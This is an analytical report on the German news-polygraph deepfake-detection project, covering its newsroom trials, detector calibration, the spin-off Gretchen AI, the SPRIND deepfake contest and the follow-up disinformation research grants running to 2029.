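Das and colleagues say that the speech services went through a risk assessment under the AI Act, but they do not name the resulting category. Schmitt and colleagues at TU Berlin are not quite consistent about how to classify such tools. In 2024 they put disinformation detectors in the limited-risk and high-risk categories, and in 2025 they treated automated fact-checking as high-risk because of its effect on freedom of expression. The category matters to anyone who wants to sell the platform, since high-risk systems carry heavier duties. Schmitt and colleagues say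 in both papers that people must be able to understand the AI's output and keep control of the decision.

### The two trials

The plan had given each broadcaster one trial, but according to the final report journalists from rbb and Deutsche Welle took part in both.

| | Newsroom trial | Investigative trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main partner in the plan | rbb | Deutsche Welle |
| Priority | speed | accuracy |
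| Target time | under 30 seconds for audio alone | minutes |
| Analysis | several services in one workflow | combined detectors and repeated passes |
| Output | scores, explanations and marked passages | also technical explanations and warnings about weaker languages |

For the newsroom trial, DFKI and its partners refined the requirements in two rounds of interviews and usability tests. The 30-second response time was a target, and the final report gives no measured times.

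The investigative version combined three kinds of detector, including BiCrossMamba-ST and the method that joins a speech model with spectral features. Combining them makes sense if they make different mistakes, but there is no published error rate for this combination. The version also reported which layers of the speech model contributed to a result. In DFKI's published study of layers, the weights are the same for every recording after training, so they describe the detector but don't explain why it flagged a particular clip. DFKI's proposed plain-language explanation, that the system recognises unnatural patterns in the sound of the voice and ignores the words spoken, is probably more useful to journalists.

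DFKI's overview lists "Truly Media integration" among its contributions to the investigative trial, but the detailed account mentions only discussions about integration. There is no sign that the new services became available on Truly Media.

### What the journalists asked for

In the early interviews, journalists asked for confidence values, explanations, fast results and transparency about automated decisions. Their later feedback led DFKI to improve the confidence display, explanations, answer format and speed. Das and colleagues conclude from the trials that journalists still need calibrated uncertainty and warnings about possible errors instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and they list this as a task for future research.

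A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Among 100 clips with a score of 80 percent, about 80 should be fake. A detector can rank clips well and still be poorly calibrated, for example if it gives 99 percent to a group of clips of which only two thirds are fake. The error rates in DFKI's papers measure how well a detector separates real from fake, so they would not show this problem.

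Calibration also has to account for the changing share of fakes. One solution is to report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a score for a fake divided by its probability for a genuine recording. Suppose a score is ten times as probable for a fake as for a genuine recording. If one in five clips of this kind is fake, the odds that the clip is fake rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71 percent. If only one in a hundred is fake, the same score gives a probability of 9 percent. Fraunhofer IDMT lists a 2024 paper by Cuccovillo, Aichroth and Köllmer that applies this approach to synthetic speech, though the institute does not link the paper to news-polygraph. Journalists would still have to estimate the share of fakes themselves, which is difficult during breaking news.

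### Evidence of success

Das and colleagues state that both trials fully met all their goals. The feedback and the changes that followed show that journalists used the software and that DFKI responded to them. However, the final report does not give the number of journalists who took part, the number of files they checked, the time they saved or the errors they found. It also does not compare work with and without the platform, or mention routine use at rbb or Deutsche Welle after the trials. DFKI submits a separate report on the project's success to the ministry, and that report may contain some of these figures.

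The final report also lists testing under real conditions among the next steps, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the trials as real-world validation. Most plausibly, the trials tested whether journalists could operate the tools and understand the results, but did not establish how often the tools were right about the material that reaches a newsroom.

In one later case, two of the partners worked together on a Deutsche Welle investigation into the Epstein files. Fraunhofer IDMT reported in July 2026 that its researcher Milica Gerhardt had analysed audio files for the broadcaster. Deutsche Welle turned to a specialist for this work, and the institute mentions "advanced forensic methods" but not the news-polygraph platform, so the case is little evidence of whether the broadcaster's journalists now use the software themselves.

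## The spin-off company and the successor grants, 2024–2026

In the final report, Das and colleagues explain that DFKI does not intend to sell the detectors it built, since it markets no products and runs no commercial platforms. They expect partners to add the methods to existing prototypes within 6 to 18 months of the project's end, and to services within two to three years. Later users could include media companies, public authorities, security agencies and corporate press offices.

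In November 2024, halfway through the grant, Tim Polzehl, Arnab Das and Daniel Röder founded the company Gretchen AI in Berlin. Polzehl led DFKI's sub-project, and he and Das co-wrote the final report with a third author. The report's section on economic prospects refers to industry partners in general and does not mention Gretchen AI.

### From the institute to the company

*Berlin gets it right* (2026), a profile from the city's business development agency, Berlin Partner, describes the founders as former DFKI researchers. At least one of them, Polzehl, held positions at both DFKI and Gretchen AI for a while. *Innovative KI-Lösungen für Medienverifikation und Desinformationsbekämpfung*, a set of slides from late 2025 or later, lists him as a senior researcher at DFKI and chief executive of Gretchen AI. The final report still lists him as project leader on 30 April 2026.

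The technology is harder to trace. DFKI's published detectors deal mainly with speech, while the company's main product analyses images. The slides present the image detectors as the company's own commercial models, but their designs seem to resemble DFKI's work. One is called "CLIPBi-Mamba", and others combine several views of the same file, much as DFKI's speech detectors do. The founders therefore probably took ideas and experience with them more than finished software. It is unclear whether Gretchen AI also licenses code that DFKI wrote with the grant.

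DFKI's *Trust in times of synthetic reality* lists both news-polygraph and Gretchen AI as projects. Berlin Partner says Gretchen AI works with public broadcasters as part of news-polygraph. The company was not one of the ten funded partners, so the agency may have conflated the founders' two roles.

A new technology company in Berlin is a welcome result for RUBIN, especially after the sale of delphai to an American firm. But the new company came out of a research institute, and the programme was meant to strengthen the companies in the alliance.

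### How the product checks a picture

The company takes its name from Goethe's *Faust*, in which Gretchen asks Faust what he really believes about religion. Germans still call a blunt question like this a "Gretchen question". On the platform, the Gretchen question is the query a user types about an image, video or recording.

Polzehl's slides describe three steps for checking a picture. First, a detector looks for signs that AI has generated or altered it. AI agents, programs that run a series of searches on their own, then search the web for earlier copies and for reports about the scene. The search covers date, action, location, people and source. Finally, a dashboard shows the findings with their sources and drafts a description of the picture.

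The second step deals with genuine photographs in a false context. One slide shows a picture with the question of whether it shows the Indian politician Sonia Gandhi as a young woman. A detector could at most show that nobody had altered the file. To answer the question, a journalist needs the original publication and its caption. According to Berlin Partner, the system supplies this context rather than simply labelling content true or false. Journalists had asked for something similar in the news-polygraph trials.

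Polzehl gives an AUC of about 97.8 percent for the company's image detector. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine picture. Like the EER, it does not measure how many false alarms a newsroom would get. According to the slides, the advantage over the best competing methods is more than 12 percent on unfamiliar material.

They also report a "500 percent" time saving over manual checking, from a test with the German news agency dpa. Both figures come from the company. A time saving cannot exceed 100 percent. If the figure means that checking became five times as fast, a ten-minute check would take two minutes, a saving of 80 percent.

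### dpa, the broadcasters and the banks

dpa was not a member of news-polygraph, but it has become the most important partner of the people who left it. Polzehl's timeline includes the introduction of an early version of the product at dpa, which he describes as having Germany's largest fact-checking team. BR24, the news service of the Bavarian public broadcaster, and the broadcaster WDR were running proof-of-concept tests. The same entry names rbb and Deutsche Welle without making clear how far they had got, so it does not establish that either had become a paying customer.

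Gretchen AI and dpa are also building a reference database of verified facts, according to Berlin Partner. This would let the software compare new claims with ones that have already been checked. dpa's fact-checkers would choose the facts, under a code of practice that requires a second person to review each check. The database would be little help with a claim that nobody has examined yet.

DFKI has worked with dpa separately on "Wegweiser KI" (AI guide), a six-month training programme on AI in newsrooms and fact-checking. More than 100 German media organisations took part.

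The company is also looking beyond journalism. Much of Polzehl's presentation addresses the German banking group DZ Bank. In its examples, a press office might react publicly to a false report, a trader might buy or sell because of one, or a caller with a cloned voice might pose as a board member and order a press release. For market monitoring, Polzehl suggests adding a report's novelty, relevance to investors and emotional tone to the five points. These are product ideas, and the slides do not show that the bank bought a product. They do suggest that the company hopes to find customers in banking, where there is more money than in newsrooms.

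### The SPRIND contest

In 2024 SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, started a contest on behalf of the digital ministry for detecting and preventing deepfake images. SPRIND's *Combating Digital Deception* (2024) reports that a jury chose twelve teams from almost 50 applications. Each team could receive up to 350,000 euros for the first seven months, and those that reached the second stage could receive up to 375,000 euros more.

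heise online's *Agency for leapfrog innovations seeks radical solutions against deepfakes* reports that each prototype had to adapt continuously to new generators and cover at least three uses, such as social media, news sites and video conferences. A team from the university in Nuremberg and the security company secunet combined several detectors. Another team, with members from the Bundeswehr University, worked on watermarks that forgers could not copy.

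Gretchen AI did not win this contest, although some accounts suggest it did. Berlin Partner says the company received the agency's "Deepfake Detection Challenge Award" in 2025. According to SPRIND's *Funke Deepfake Detection and Prevention*, in November 2025 the jury chose itsreal.media, a team led by the film director Christoph Behl, from the seven remaining teams. Gretchen AI is not on either of SPRIND's lists, but the teams competed mostly under project names.

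The "award" was most likely a funded place in the contest. Polzehl's timeline lists it alongside the company's founding at the end of 2024, when SPRIND selected the first twelve teams. He also reports that his team succeeded in both stages, which would have made it eligible for the full 725,000 euros.

Polzehl claims the lead on the contest's leaderboard from August 2025, but SPRIND credits the winners with the highest recognition rates for fully generated and authentic images. The statements could refer to different tests or dates, but the jury's final decision is the better guide to the result.

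Other prizes are easier to confirm. In 2025 Gretchen AI was the "Most Promising Start-up" in cybersecurity among the start-ups that DFKI and the French institute Inria presented at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, according to DFKI's *VivaTech 2025*. In May 2026 it won the artificial intelligence category of Berlin's Deep Tech Award, ahead of the finalists Accessful and LiveEO. According to Invest in Berlin (2026), the prize was 10,000 euros and the award's five categories drew more than 84 applications in total.

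Berlin Partner also mentions a nomination for the 2025 innovation prize of Berlin and Brandenburg. *Innovationspreis Berlin Brandenburg 2025* (Senatsverwaltung für Wirtschaft, Energie und Betriebe Berlin, 2025) reports that the jury picked ten of 106 entries. These prizes reward promising technology and business plans and do not measure how often the product is right in daily use.

### New money from the research ministry

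The research ministry began a new round of disinformation grants just before news-polygraph ended. According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *News from the faculty*, eleven projects received their funding certificates in Berlin on 16 March 2026 and will run until 2029. The round is part of the ministry's IT security research, so applicants no longer had to present deepfake detection as regional business development.

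The reported 40 million euros may not be for these eleven projects alone. *40 million euros to combat online disinformation* (2026), a report on the government-backed site deutschland.de, mentions a second selection round planned for 2026, then says total funding should exceed 40 million. Even if the eleven projects received all 40 million, they would average about 3.6 million euros each, well under half of news-polygraph's federal grant. BOSNET, a project for public authorities under the same programme, receives about 2.5 million, according to the German science news service idw.

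Deutsche Welle takes part in three of the ministry's new projects: Fake-O-Meter, CleanFeed and PADSE. The announcements by Deutsche Welle, DFKI, Fraunhofer FOKUS and the university in Weimar do not state the amounts of the individual grants.

### Fake-O-Meter: an assistant for the public

Fake-O-Meter started in May 2026 and will run through February 2029. DFKI leads it and develops the technology with TU Berlin and the university in Magdeburg. The university of applied sciences in Jena studies how extremists in Germany communicate. dpa contributes fact-checks and develops training for journalists and the public, while Deutsche Welle works out uses for media professionals.

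Unlike news-polygraph, Fake-O-Meter is also for members of the public, who will be able to send a chatbot a photo, video or recording, or an argument they heard from a relative. DW's *Fake-o-Meter* describes a language model that explains terms and political background and adapts to the user's way of talking. The partners also plan "pre-bunking" campaigns around elections, which warn people about misleading claims and techniques before they encounter them.

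The change of audience makes mistakes harder to catch. A friendly chatbot will give written explanations to people without training in verification, and in TU Berlin's experiment this kind of explanation led crowdworkers to trust the AI too much.

To address the risk, DFKI's *Fake-O-Meter* promises evidence and trusted sources instead of automated verdicts, with fact-checkers and editors involved throughout. Deutsche Welle, however, writes that users will be able to confirm or debunk claims in real time, which sounds much more like a verdict. Editors can review the fact-checks behind the system, but they can hardly read every answer before a user sees it.

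The AfD's objection in parliament is also stronger here than it was against a tool for newsrooms. The government had said it confines itself to foreign manipulation, but this project studies German extremists and its publicly funded chatbot discusses domestic politics. However, the fact-checks come from dpa, not a ministry, and nobody has to use the chatbot. Much will depend on whether users can see which source an answer relies on and challenge it.

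### CleanFeed, PADSE and VeraXtract

CleanFeed takes the opposite approach and aims to make genuine material easier to recognise. The project began in April 2026 under Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin research institute, with Deutsche Welle and the media technology companies castlabs and G&L. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Launch of the CleanFeed Research Project*, the goal is to trace audiovisual material through editing, redistribution and streaming. Digital markers would carry information about the material's origin.

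The partners also want to show readers how a newsroom produced a story. According to DW's *Three New Research Projects for Better Verification and More Transparency*, this might include which sources the journalists used, how they checked them and whether an earlier version contained errors.

PADSE continues the work on fake audio. Fraunhofer IDMT leads it, with Deutsche Welle and Bauhaus-Universität Weimar as partners. They want to detect manipulated speech partly from an individual's voice and speaking habits. If a newsroom has many genuine recordings of a chancellor, for instance, software could compare a suspicious clip with the chancellor's usual pronunciation and phrasing.

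This could help with the main weakness of DFKI's detectors, which lose accuracy on fakes from unfamiliar generators, because the comparison depends more on the real speaker than on the software that made the fake. It would be of little use for an unknown eyewitness, and a cold or a bad telephone line might make a genuine recording look suspicious.

VeraXtract is an older grant that runs from September 2024 to August 2027. It overlapped with news-polygraph for 20 months, so it is not strictly a successor. Vera Schmitt's group at TU Berlin uses it to identify disinformation narratives, the larger stories that connect individual false claims, and to tailor explanations to each user. According to the group's *BMBF Project* page for VeraXtract, the grant also pays for expanding the group and lets Schmitt supervise doctoral students independently. Deutsche Welle, DFKI, Ubermetrics, delphai and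 dpa are associate partners.

| Project | Period | Partners from news-polygraph | Connection with its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-O-Meter | May 2026 – February 2029 | DFKI, TU Berlin, Deutsche Welle | deepfake detection and explanations; reuse of tools likely |
| PADSE | 2026–2029 | Fraunhofer IDMT, Deutsche Welle | audio forensics; reuse of methods plausible |
| CleanFeed | from April 2026 | Deutsche Welle | shared partner; different technical approach |
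| VeraXtract | September 2024 – August 2027 | TU Berlin; four others as associates | text analysis and explanations; reuse of methods plausible |

The last column is a judgement based on the projects' aims and members, because none of their descriptions names a news-polygraph tool as a component. Deutsche Welle says only that its three new projects build on its own earlier work, which may not mean news-polygraph, since its team had worked on verification for many years. Reuse seems most likely in Fake-O-Meter, because DFKI would have little reason to build audio and video detectors from scratch.

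### The platform after April 2026

The shared platform's future is less certain than that of its parts. Das and colleagues call it a proven foundation for future research and mention a possible next phase of innovation. They describe plans for using the results but do not name an organisation that would run the platform after the grant.

To keep it available, someone would have to pay for the rented cloud servers that DFKI's four services ran on, maintain the connections between the partners' programs and retrain the detectors as new generators appear. DFKI has ruled out running a commercial platform, and Gretchen AI has its own competing product to maintain.

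Berlin Partner's profile, published four weeks after the grant ended, describes the work with broadcasters under the news-polygraph name in the present tense. The present tense may reflect continued use or information from before the end of April. It is unclear whether the platform was still running in December 2026 and who maintained it.
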